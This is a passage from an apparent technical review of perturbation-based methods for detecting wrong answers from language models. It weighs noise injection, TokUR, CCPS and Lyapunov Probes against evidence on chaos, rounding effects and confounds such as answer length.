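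This number-by-number count can miss growth in the disturbance as a whole. A hidden state in Qwen2-14B has 5,120 numbers. If each changes by 2% of the original disturbance, every one counts as a contraction, but the total length of the disturbance has grown by a factor of √5120 × 0.02, or about 1.4.

Whether a disturbance appears to grow also depends on whether its size is measured in absolute terms or relative to the hidden state. Li and colleagues found that the hidden state gets longer by about 32% per layer at first and 8% per layer later, which makes it more than eight times as long at layer 38 as at layer 10. A disturbance that grew fivefold over those layers would have shrunk by over a third relative to the hidden state. Jones found that the hidden state grew much faster than the disturbance in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, but at nearly the same rate in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

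Li and colleagues also define an exponent across generation steps, which would be closer to measuring how written reasoning diverges, but they measure only the exponent across layers.

### Rounding errors and the choice of noise level

Computers can't represent arbitrarily small changes, so there is a lower limit to useful noise. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, explored this limit with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved an input embedding x by a distance ε in a direction v and measured

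D(ε) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

where f is the final hidden state. With perfect arithmetic, D would approach a fixed value as ε shrinks. In practice, the researchers found three regimes.

In the first case, the disturbance is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays identical to the last bit. For one prompt in 32-bit arithmetic, the largest disturbance that left the output unchanged averaged about 9 × 10^-11 across 4,096 directions.

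Just above that threshold is the chaotic regime, in which rounding dominates. The output stays the same for long stretches and then jumps. At ε = 10^-10, directions that should barely affect the model produced as much growth as the most sensitive ones. At ε = 0.1, the true response outweighed the rounding, and the sensitive directions stood out. Islam and colleagues call this regime signal-dominated. They don't say exactly where it begins, and the thresholds depend on the number format. They are higher in BF16 than in 32-bit arithmetic, and lower in 64-bit arithmetic.

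Growth factors in the chaotic regime can be large even when the output barely changes. If the output changes by 0.0001 after a disturbance of 10^-10, D is one million. On TruthfulQA questions, Llama's final hidden state drifted by at most 0.015 over the whole range of tiny disturbances. To see changes in the chosen token, Islam and colleagues had to construct a near-tie between the top two tokens. In a square reaching 10^-8 in each direction from that point, about 16% of neighbouring grid points led to different tokens. As in Du and colleagues' comparison, tiny disturbances mattered where the model was already close to undecided.

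For error detection, the noise should fall in the signal-dominated regime, because the margin formula assumes that the model responds in proportion to the noise, which isn't true in the other two regimes. If the noise is too weak, every answer looks perfectly stable, or the score reflects how a particular machine rounds numbers. If it is too strong, it may change what the question means.

Doubling the noise should roughly double the shift in the hidden states. In the middle layers of their model, Jaca and colleagues found that the shift grew with the noise to the power 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1. Below a certain noise level, the shift stayed at a floor set by rounding. They put this floor at about 5 × 10^-4 for a single activation and used noise of total length 3.5 or 4 × 10^-4 in the embeddings. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they refer to different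 spaces, but the noise may have worked partly by changing how the computer rounded later results.

Rounding can also imitate chaos. One standard method places two copies of a system a distance ε apart, measures their distance after each step and resets it to ε. If rounding adds relative noise of size s to each copy, Jones estimates that the method gives roughly the larger of the true exponent λ and ln(√2 · s/ε). With s = 10^-4 and ε = 10^-6, the measured exponent would be about 5 per step even if the true one were negative. Repeating the measurement with a different ε reveals the error, because the true exponent doesn't depend on ε. Averaging can also reduce the error. In one test by Islam and colleagues, rounding raised a sensitivity estimate to over 900, compared with a theoretical value of 615, and averaging over ten slightly noisy passes brought it down to about 600.

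Noise levels must also be converted before they can be compared between papers. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* gives its noise as a standard deviation for each number in the embedding. With 768 numbers per token, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives each token a noise vector of length about 0.28, roughly 700 times the length that Jaca and colleagues spread over a whole prompt.

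### Whether wrong answers diverge more

Most of these measurements can't show whether divergence is a sign of error. Jaca and colleagues' example prompts are for essays reviewing propulsion systems for interstellar travel and explaining how childhood shapes personality. Such essays have no single correct answer, and the researchers don't test whether divergence is related to correctness. Islam and colleagues measure single passes through the model and don't score answers.

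Li and colleagues measured accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions. When they set the smallest 5% of the values in each layer's output to zero, accuracy fell by more than 20%. It still fell by nearly 14% when they zeroed a much smaller share, which the paper gives as 0.5% in one place and 0.05% in another. They take this as confirmation that the model is chaotic. But the test damages every layer instead of following one small disturbance, and any model that relies on those values would get worse without them. The test also measures only average accuracy, so it can't show whether the more sensitive answers were the wrong ones.

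The most favourable evidence comes from *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, which compares right and wrong answers. CODI and COCONUT, both built on the small model GPT-2, reason through six hidden states instead of written steps. In the versions with extra supervision of each step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 moved the hidden states further on average when the answer was wrong. The paper reports no AUROC, so the two groups may overlap a great deal. Its 8,792 questions also include the GSM8K training set, which both systems had trained on, so familiarity alone could have made some answers both correct and stable.

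Jones tested more directly whether the exponents were related to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems in the ordinary way, and Jones separately checked whether the continuous loop was chaotic for each prompt. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on the chaotic prompts. After Jones adjusted for difficulty using measures fixed in advance, the difference fell to 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7. The entropy of the first token alone accounted for nearly all of the original gap.

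In a second comparison, Jones added a small vector to the model's activations, which switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic on 508 of 1,000 prompts. On the same prompt, accuracy was 0.36 points higher when the loop was chaotic, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.08. In these tests, chaos was associated with errors because hard problems tended to produce both, and a signal that needs no added noise accounted for this association. However, the loop didn't generate the answers, so divergence between written solutions could still provide additional information about errors.

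### Different words, same answer

Even in written solutions, distance alone is a poor guide to whether the reasoning changed. Suppose one run on Ana's question begins "The pens cost 12 dollars" and another begins "First, the pens cost 12 dollars". Every later word is in a different position, so a token-by-token comparison gives a large distance, although both runs do the same sums and end with 8. A third run might copy the first but write 24 instead of 22, which leads it to the wrong answer, 6, yet its distance from the first run would be much smaller. Aligning the runs before comparing them would correct for the shift, but a harmless synonym would still count as a difference.

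Real texts often diverge in this harmless way. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B solve the 164 programming problems of HumanEval in both number formats, the texts differed on about 121 problems (73.8%), but the test result changed on only four (2.4%). On GSM8K, however, 42 of the 59 TinyLlama texts that diverged ended with a different final answer. TinyLlama solves only about 2% of these problems under a similar prompt, so many of its answers may have been little better than guesses.

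The type of task also affects how soon texts diverge. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 41% of the texts on GSM8K problems diverged within 128 tokens, compared with 81% on the easier ARC science questions and 74% on the harder ones. The difference between the two science sets is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that texts diverge more on harder questions. Perhaps calculations leave less freedom of wording than explanations do.

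Some splits, however, involve more than wording. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that changed between formats. A score that gave digits more weight might detect more of the consequential splits than raw distance does.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16 on different hardware set-ups. Its accuracy on the MATH500 problems had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, but the length of its answer to a given question typically had a standard deviation of almost 2,800 tokens. Du and colleagues show how individual changes can cancel out. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but switching to FP16 made 9 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. When two runs give different final answers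 to a question with one correct answer, at least one must be wrong, but how far apart they are doesn't show which.

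## Experiments that add noise during generation and check the answers

Disagreement between runs can still be a sign that an answer is wrong. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliable that sign is.

### Noise injection

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions ten times. Before each run, the researchers drew a random vector with every entry between 0 and 0.07 and added it to the activations of the feed-forward parts in layers 20 to 32, roughly the top third of the network. The vector stayed the same for every token and layer in a run, so each run came from a slightly altered but consistent model.

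The error score is answer entropy,

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of the ten runs that end in answer j. The reasoning before the final number doesn't count. If all ten runs on Ana's question end in 8, the entropy is 0. If six end in 6 and four in 8, it is 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and if five different answers get two runs each, it is 1.61. An error here means a wrong majority answer.

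In the first of two designs, the model used greedy decoding, so only the noise could make runs differ. Entropy tended to be higher when the majority answer was wrong.

The second design tested whether noise improves on ordinary sampling. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.5, both without and with noise. Noise raised the AUROC from 0.7156 to 0.7614. Accuracy barely changed, going from 23.64% to 24.09%, a difference of about six questions. Each condition's majority answers come from its own runs, so the two AUROCs don't refer to exactly the same errors, but with such similar accuracy this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

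Llama 2's low accuracy is a more serious limitation. It got about a quarter of the questions right, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, gets about 92% of GSM8K questions right. A stronger model makes few errors, and they may be of a different kind, such as a misreading that it repeats in every run.

### What the noise adds to sampling

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also compared the entropy from noise alone with the entropy from sampling alone, question by question. The correlation was 0.58, so each score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Many questions therefore look stable under one test and unstable under the other, and each test may catch errors that the other misses.

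However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of entropy. Estimates from two batches of ten ordinary samples would also correlate imperfectly, and the paper doesn't report how closely. The correlation also doesn't show that the variation they don't share is related to correctness, though the higher AUROC is better evidence of that.

On GSM8K, the AUROC without noise levelled off between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, while adding noise at 0.8 raised it further. This suggests that noise does more than make the answers more varied, which a higher temperature would also do. The results also suggest that 0.5 wasn't the best temperature for the comparison without noise. The researchers kept it at 0.5 in their main tests, but tuned the noise level on validation data.

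Those tests covered six models and three datasets. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA has factual questions with short free-form answers. The table gives the AUROC without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
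| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CommonsenseQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that the effects of noise accumulate over several reasoning steps, which the short TriviaQA answers don't have.

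On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. Noise improved five other uncertainty scores for Llama 2 7B by between 0.005 and 0.017. One of the five, predictive entropy, which uses token probabilities, reached 0.793 without noise, and none of the other four reached that level even with noise.

Shuffling the worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well as internal noise for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.783 against 0.785). On GSM8K, shuffling didn't help (0.761 against 0.765 for plain sampling).

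### The choice of noise

The distribution of the noise made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, bounded Gaussian noise did about as well as uniform noise with the same mean and variance. Noise centred on zero gave Llama 3.2 3B an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.728 for all-positive noise, so the benefit doesn't depend on pushing every activation upwards.

Reusing the same noise vector in every layer gave Llama 3.2 3B an AUROC of 0.827 on GSM8K, compared with 0.802 for separate vectors in each layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so independent vectors partly cancel out.

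The researchers chose the noise level separately for each model and dataset. On TriviaQA, for example, the upper limit was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.11 for Gemma. When they used a single level for Llama 3.2 3B, set relative to the size of its activations, only a little over half of the gain remained, with an AUROC of 0.799 on GSM8K. Someone without labelled questions from the task should probably expect the smaller gain.

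Noise injection also requires ten full answers to each question. It is not noticeably slower than ordinary sampling, because the model can generate all ten at once with different noise in each.

### The Bayesian interpretation and its weak point

Many different settings of a model's weights would fit its training data about equally well. A Bayesian would average over all of them:

p(answer | question, data) = average of p(answer | question, ω) over weights ω drawn from p(ω | data)

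The distribution p(ω | data) is called the posterior. Plausible settings of ω should agree where the data settle an answer but may disagree elsewhere, and that disagreement is epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute the posterior for a large language model, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution. They vary only the biases, which are constants that the feed-forward layers add to their results, and keep the other weights fixed. Adding noise to the activations has approximately the same effect as changing these biases.

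They also argue that changing the biases resembles changing the other weights. Suppose a layer computes one output from inputs h_j, and the same random amount ε is added to each of that output's weights. The weighted sum then shifts by ε Σ_j h_j, as it would if the bias had changed by that amount. A single change to the bias can approximate this shift only if the sum of the inputs is similar from token to token. If every weight gets its own random amount, the shift depends on the individual inputs, so no single change to the bias can reproduce it.

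The weak point in the Bayesian interpretation is that the researchers choose the noise distribution instead of learning it from the training data. A real posterior would let each weight vary only as much as the training data allow, but the injected noise gives every bias the same range. A posterior also shouldn't depend on the test questions, but the range chosen for Mistral went up to 0.03 on GSM8K, 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.01 on TriviaQA. The paper describes the distribution as centred on the original model, but the noise is never negative, so the original model is at the edge. The measured AUROCs don't depend on the Bayesian interpretation, but an answer that stays the same under this noise might still change under other weights that fit the training data equally well.

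For long answers, it is also doubtful that noise reveals only epistemic uncertainty and sampling only aleatoric uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) treats variation in reasoning as the combined result of uncertainty in the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding, with that uncertainty carrying over from step to step.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to prevent errors as well as detect them. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculate which change to the activations would most increase a confidence score, and apply that change instead of random noise while the model writes. They report fewer wrong answers on a range of reasoning tasks. If this holds, low confidence isn't merely a by-product of hard questions, though the result concerns confidence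 rather than sensitivity to noise.

### TokUR and the effect of length

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, start from the same Bayesian idea but use it to predict which answers to the original question are wrong. The unaltered model writes one solution, and the researchers check whether its final answer is correct. They then use noisy copies of the model to recalculate the probabilities at every token of that solution.

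The noise goes into the attention weights that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. For a weight matrix W₀, a noisy copy is

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

where ε contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and U′ contains the eight output directions in which W₀ acts most strongly. The researchers draw two such copies for each estimate and calculate three scores per token. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their separate entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

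Only the epistemic part of the total uncertainty measures sensitivity to the noise. Suppose the next token is either "22" or "24". If one copy gives them 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 50% each. Total uncertainty is then about 0.69, of which about 0.33 is aleatoric and 0.37 epistemic. If both copies give 50% to each token, the total is the same, but the epistemic part is zero because the noise did not change the probabilities.

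A solution's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.829. The best of the other methods in the main comparison, a confidence measure called Self-Certainty, had 0.764. But on GSM8K, DeepConf did better than TokUR, with 0.833 against 0.810.

Much of TokUR's lead comes from solution length. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so a sum over their tokens tends to be higher whatever is being summed. The other methods in the main comparison mostly use per-token averages, which lose this advantage. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues test this effect. For the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on MATH500, solution length alone had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.794 for the plain sum of log-probabilities and 0.806 for TokUR's total uncertainty. Averaging TokUR's total uncertainty per token lowered its AUROC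 to 0.571. Across both Llama models and three maths datasets, TokUR's total uncertainty beat the plain sum of log-probabilities by only 0.008 to 0.014.

Summed epistemic uncertainty, the part that measures sensitivity, had a lower AUROC than summed aleatoric uncertainty in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models and the three maths datasets. The aleatoric score is the ordinary token entropy of two slightly altered models, so it might have worked just as well without noise. The paper doesn't report the unaltered model's summed token entropy, which would settle this.

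Sensitivity looks more useful when uncertainty is averaged per token to remove the effect of length. For Llama-3.2-1B, epistemic uncertainty averaged this way had an AUROC of 0.616 on MATH500 and 0.621 on DeepScaleR, a harder set of problems, compared with 0.571 and 0.561 for ordinary token entropy. On GSM8K, token entropy did better, with 0.712 compared with 0.660 for epistemic uncertainty.

The researchers also used the per-token score to choose among 16 sampled answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions couldn't help the score. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, the chosen answer was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.1% when they chose by log-probability.

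In another test of TokUR, 5,500 maths problems were sorted into 11 levels of difficulty by how often Qwen2.5-3B failed them in ten attempts. Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers had higher TokUR scores than its right ones at every level, although the separation was weaker on harder problems. In Jones's experiment, by contrast, the link between chaos and errors disappeared after adjustment for difficulty. But the TokUR scores are sums over tokens, so the length of the answers could still explain part of the difference within each level.

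### Divergence along the whole trajectory

Because TokUR keeps the text fixed and noise injection compares only final answers, neither shows whether reasoning diverges more when it leads to a wrong answer. The most direct evidence on this is still *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, in which embedding noise moved the hidden states further on questions that CODI and COCONUT got wrong.

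Both systems always take six hidden steps, so reasoning length can't explain this result, but question length might. The noise has a fixed standard deviation for each number in the embeddings, so a question with twice as many tokens receives about 1.4 times as much noise in total. If longer questions are harder, wrong answers would show more divergence for that reason alone. The paper doesn't adjust for question length. It also reports the difference only at the two lower noise levels, not at the highest (a standard deviation of 1.0).

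Without noise, the average paths of right and wrong answers nearly coincided when the researchers projected them onto the two main directions of variation. This suggests that noise may reveal a difference that is not visible in the ordinary trajectories, although the plots show the versions without extra supervision and the noise results come from the versions with it.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) shows why such noise can't reveal every error. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the hidden reasoning of several systems, including CODI and a similar one called PCCoT. They chose from six noise levels, using the strongest that kept accuracy within two percentage points of the model without noise. The noise changed the answer on between a fifth and a half of the questions, depending on the system. But half of the errors that CODI and PCCoT made without noise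 recurred in all 16 noisy runs.

Answer entropy is zero for these stable errors. Even if every right answer were perfectly stable, the stable errors would tie with the right answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. The other errors would rank above the right answers. With half the errors stable, the AUROC could be at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Distances between hidden states might separate errors from right answers better, because the states can change even when the answer doesn't.

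No published study of models that write out their reasoning seems to have perturbed the input, measured divergence over the whole solution, and reported how well that divergence predicts wrong answers. Jaca and colleagues follow whole trajectories but don't check the answers, and Wen and colleagues use embedding noise to find unreliable steps.

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) comes closest to this kind of experiment. The researchers looked for a word in each GSM8K question that seemed unnecessary, and stopped Qwen-3.5-4B from reading it by zeroing the stored numbers that later tokens use to access it. An AI judge found that the new solution differed from the original in its reasoning, not just its wording, in 29.4% of cases. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. A wrong answer became right in 13.5% and a right one became wrong in 4.6%. The remaining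 4.9% must have gone from one wrong answer to another, so about four in five of the changed answers had originally been wrong.

That is encouraging for sensitivity as an error signal. But the sample includes only questions in which the researchers found such a word, and a changed answer is evidence of error only if errors were rarer among the answers that stayed the same. The comparison also doesn't relate the amount of divergence to correctness.

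Experiments that resample without added noise give less support for treating instability as a sign of error. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) stopped solutions partway, had the model finish each one several times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Right answers weren't always more stable than wrong ones, because models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

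Recording only whether two texts diverge wouldn't work for long solutions, because rounding alone can make them diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a retitled version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, reports that this happened to over 90% of a reasoning model's MATH500 solutions in BF16.

Length is also a problem when measuring how far the hidden states move. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that longer solutions automatically change a trajectory's statistics, which makes comparisons between easy and hard problems misleading. After they corrected for length, difficulty was still related to the trajectory's shape. Without this correction, a divergence score could succeed because wrong solutions are longer, which largely explains TokUR's success.

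## Detectors trained on how a model responds to perturbation

Noise injection and TokUR use a fixed formula to turn a model's response to noise into a score. Two other detectors, CCPS and Lyapunov Probes, instead record the response in more detail and use a classifier, trained on questions with known answers, to identify which responses go with mistakes. Both predict wrong answers to the original question, and both beat most of their rivals in their developers' tests, but it is much less clear that they succeed because of the perturbation.

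### How CCPS works

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, start from the idea that the hidden states behind a confident answer should be stable under perturbation. Their method, CCPS, leaves the language model unchanged, lets it answer normally, and then goes through the answer token by token.

For each token, CCPS takes the final hidden state h, from which the model computed its logits. It calculates the gradient of −log p with respect to h, where p is the probability of the token that the model wrote. This gradient points in the direction in which p falls fastest. CCPS scales the gradient to length 1, moves h along it by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and recomputes the logits and probabilities at each distance. This is a much harsher test than random noise of the same length. In Llama-3.1-8B, where h has 4,096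 numbers, a random push would typically have only about 1/64 of its length in that direction.

CCPS describes each token with 75 numbers. Twelve come from the unperturbed run, including the token's probability, the entropy and the decision margin. The other 63 measure the effect of the perturbation, mostly as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of some quantity over the five steps.

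One of the 63 is epsilon-to-flip, the size of the smallest push that changes the top token. A larger value should mean a more secure answer. Suppose the model answers "B" with a margin of 3 over "C", and each unit of push lowers the margin by 0.5. A push of 6 closes the gap, so among the five sizes tried, the change first appears at 8. If the margin were 1, a push of 2 would close the gap, and the change would first appear at 4.

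Four of the 75 numbers are not useful because they summarise the distances between the original and pushed hidden states, which are the same (4, 8, 12, 16 and 20) for practically every token.

A small neural network then predicts whether the answer is right. In the multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a single letter, so the network receives one set of 75 numbers. Open-ended answers can have up to 30 tokens, and a slightly larger network combines the tokens' numbers. The network first learns to separate right and wrong answers in an intermediate space, then to output the probability that an answer is right. The multiple-choice version has only 9,542 trainable parameters.

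### Ranking and calibration results

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the detectors on about 18,600 questions from 16 datasets and tested them on two others, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, which they used in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 harder multiple-choice questions. They calculated each score separately for every subject and then averaged the results, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising which subjects were hard.

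The two main competing methods also require training. LitCab adds a layer that uses the final hidden state to adjust the logits, and its confidence score is the geometric mean of the answer tokens' adjusted probabilities. Calibration Tuning fine-tunes the model to answer accurately when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. The table gives AUROCs in the order CCPS / LitCab / Calibration Tuning.

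| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro | MMLU, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 / 0.771 / 0.628 | 0.679 / 0.636 / 0.573 | 0.693 / 0.660 / 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.816 / 0.653 / 0.648 | 0.740 / 0.680 / 0.566 | 0.666 / 0.625 / 0.693 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.833 / 0.782 / 0.565 | 0.772 / 0.601 / 0.543 | 0.714 / 0.664 / 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.828 / 0.672 / 0.516 | 0.778 / 0.703 / 0.499 | 0.664 / 0.623 / 0.563 |

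CCPS did best in nine of the twelve comparisons. It tied with LitCab on Llama's multiple-choice answers and lost to Calibration Tuning on open-ended answers from the two smaller models. Its advantage was largest on multiple-choice questions, where the models wrote no reasoning.

Some of the baselines were weak. Calibration Tuning performed close to chance on Qwen2.5-32B's multiple-choice answers, so the fine-tuning probably failed there. P(IK) and SAPLMA, which probe hidden states from an ordinary run, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56 throughout, far below what such probes achieve in later work. On the multiple-choice version of MMLU, SAPLMA's accuracy was about the same as the share of right answers, as would happen if it labelled nearly every answer as right.

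CCPS was also the best-calibrated method in all twelve comparisons. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.06 on multiple-choice MMLU, 0.04 to 0.05 on MMLU-Pro and 0.07 to 0.09 on open-ended answers. LitCab's ranged from 0.09 to 0.50.

However, two of LitCab's highest values can't be right if the paper calculated its ECE and Brier score from the same confidence scores. An average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error, so the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE. For Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice MMLU, LitCab's ECE is 0.456, which requires a Brier score of at least 0.208, but the paper gives 0.200. For Qwen2.5-32B, the minimum is 0.187, but the paper gives 0.159. CCPS still has lower Brier scores than LitCab in all twelve comparisons, so it is probably better calibrated, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

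### What the push can measure

CCPS applies its perturbation after the last layer, so the perturbation never passes through attention or feed-forward layers and never affects a later token. CCPS therefore doesn't test whether the model's reasoning is stable.

A short calculation shows how little the push depends on. Let w_j again be token j's row of the unembedding matrix, and μ the probability-weighted average of these rows. If h is the state after the final normalisation, the gradient of −log p for token i is μ − w_i. A push of size ε therefore changes the logit of any token j to

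z_j(ε) = z_j + ε · w_j · (μ − w_i) / ‖μ − w_i‖

Everything on the right-hand side follows from the original logits and the unembedding matrix, which is the same for every question. Every push therefore has the same effect on two questions with the same logits. The only other information CCPS uses is the length of h, which it records directly and which affects the angle between the original and pushed states. The radius Liu and colleagues compute in *Beyond Confidence* has a similar limitation, because it also concerns a shift in the final hidden state.

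If only two tokens, a and b, have any real probability, the formula becomes even simpler:

epsilon-to-flip = m / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where m is the decision margin. For a given pair of letters, epsilon-to-flip is just the margin in different units, so it can't separate the two earlier answers that shared a confidence of 88%.

The 63 response features may still be useful. A model has over 100,000 logits, and the 12 ordinary features summarise them crudely. The push depends on how all the competing tokens relate to the chosen one, which the entropy and the margin don't fully capture. So CCPS might extract more information from an ordinary run than simpler scores do, even though the push adds no information about how the model reached its answer.

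Neither the paper nor its appendices include an ablation that removes the perturbation features and trains the same network on the 12 ordinary features alone. They also don't compare CCPS with the plain probability of the chosen answer.

The CCPS paper includes an analysis with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The entropy of the original output was consistently among the important features, and higher entropy made CCPS less confident. Several response features also ranked highly, including the margin that remained after a perturbation, and a higher epsilon-to-flip raised confidence. But the trained network can rely on a response feature that largely duplicates the original margin, so SHAP can't show how much accuracy the network would lose without that feature.

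### Lyapunov Probes

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2026) divides the space of a model's hidden states into three regions. In the first, the model can answer correctly, and small disturbances don't affect it. In the second, it reliably identifies the question as one it can't answer. Between the two is an unstable boundary, where a small disturbance can change the response and where Luan and colleagues expect most false answers to arise. The scheme has no region for answers that are stable but wrong, such as when a model always answers 22 to Ana's question.

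The name refers to Lyapunov functions, not the Lyapunov exponent. A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles down. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction falls as the pendulum swings and is lowest when it hangs still, so the pendulum must come to rest. Luan and colleagues train a probe whose confidence plays a similar role with the sign reversed, so it should be highest for the undisturbed state and fall as the disturbance grows.

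The probe outputs V(h, δ), an estimated probability that the model's answer is right. The input h is the hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer, and δ is the size of the disturbance, measured as the cosine distance between the original and the disturbed state. The researchers create disturbances by replacing words, inserting random tokens, rearranging sentences or adding Gaussian noise to the hidden states. Some of these changes could alter a question's meaning.

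Training has two stages. In the first, the probe learns to predict from undisturbed states whether the model answers correctly. In the second, the researchers gradually add a penalty,

λ · average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

which is zero whenever confidence falls as δ grows and positive when it rises. The weight λ increases during this stage.

The probe can satisfy this penalty even if the language model isn't unstable, because it receives δ as an input and can lower its confidence whenever δ is larger, for right and wrong answers alike. Luan and colleagues show that as δ rises from 0 to 1, the probe's average score for Qwen-3-4B falls smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50, while the scores of ordinary probes fluctuate. The training rewards a smooth fall, so this result doesn't confirm, as they claim, that the probe has captured the model's stability. The pendulum analogy is also incomplete, because a pendulum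 loses energy over time, but the training doesn't test whether a disturbed hidden state returns to its original path in later layers.

The tests covered four language models on TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame), CoQA (questions asked in a conversation) and MMLU. Three of the four baselines needed no training on hidden states: the model's stated confidence, the average log-probability of its answer, and token probabilities from a smaller second model. The fourth was an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness from hidden states.

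Luan and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged answers that belong to the class of interest, and recall is the share of that class that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to that class's share of the data, so values from different datasets aren't comparable.

The Lyapunov Probe beat the ordinary probe in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the average gain was only 0.023. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 6.2%, which doesn't match its results. The gain averaged 0.055 on TriviaQA and 0.013 on the other three datasets, and it never exceeded 0.008 on MMLU. In eight tests with two vision-language models, the gain averaged 0.020.

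The ablations, all on TriviaQA, help to explain where the gain comes from. The table gives the AUPRC for each version.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Lyapunov Probe | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.655 |
| Without perturbed data | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.657 |
| Without the constraint | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.742 | 0.625 |
| With a single layer | 0.773 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.605 |
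| Without two-stage training | 0.820 | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.760 | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.633 |

Removing the constraint lowered the AUPRC by 0.042 on average, and using a single layer lowered it by about as much. Removing the perturbed data lowered it by only 0.011, and Llama-3-8B accounted for almost all of that drop. Two of the four models did slightly better without that data. Luan and colleagues describe a loss of 2 to 4 points from this change, which matches only the result for Llama-3-8B.

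These results suggest that the constraint helps, but mostly for a different reason than its designers give. The penalty depends on how V changes with δ, so one can calculate it by varying δ in the probe without perturbing the language model. The penalty may then work as a regulariser, which stops a classifier from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. For three of the four models, there is little sign that the probe learned anything useful from how hidden states respond to actual perturbations. The score trained to predict correctness, V(h, 0), needs no perturbation when the probe is in use.

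### Transfer to new tasks and models

A detector trained on labelled examples may learn patterns specific to its training data. CCPS passed an initial test of this on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which weren't among its 16 training datasets, although their questions had a similar format to the training questions.

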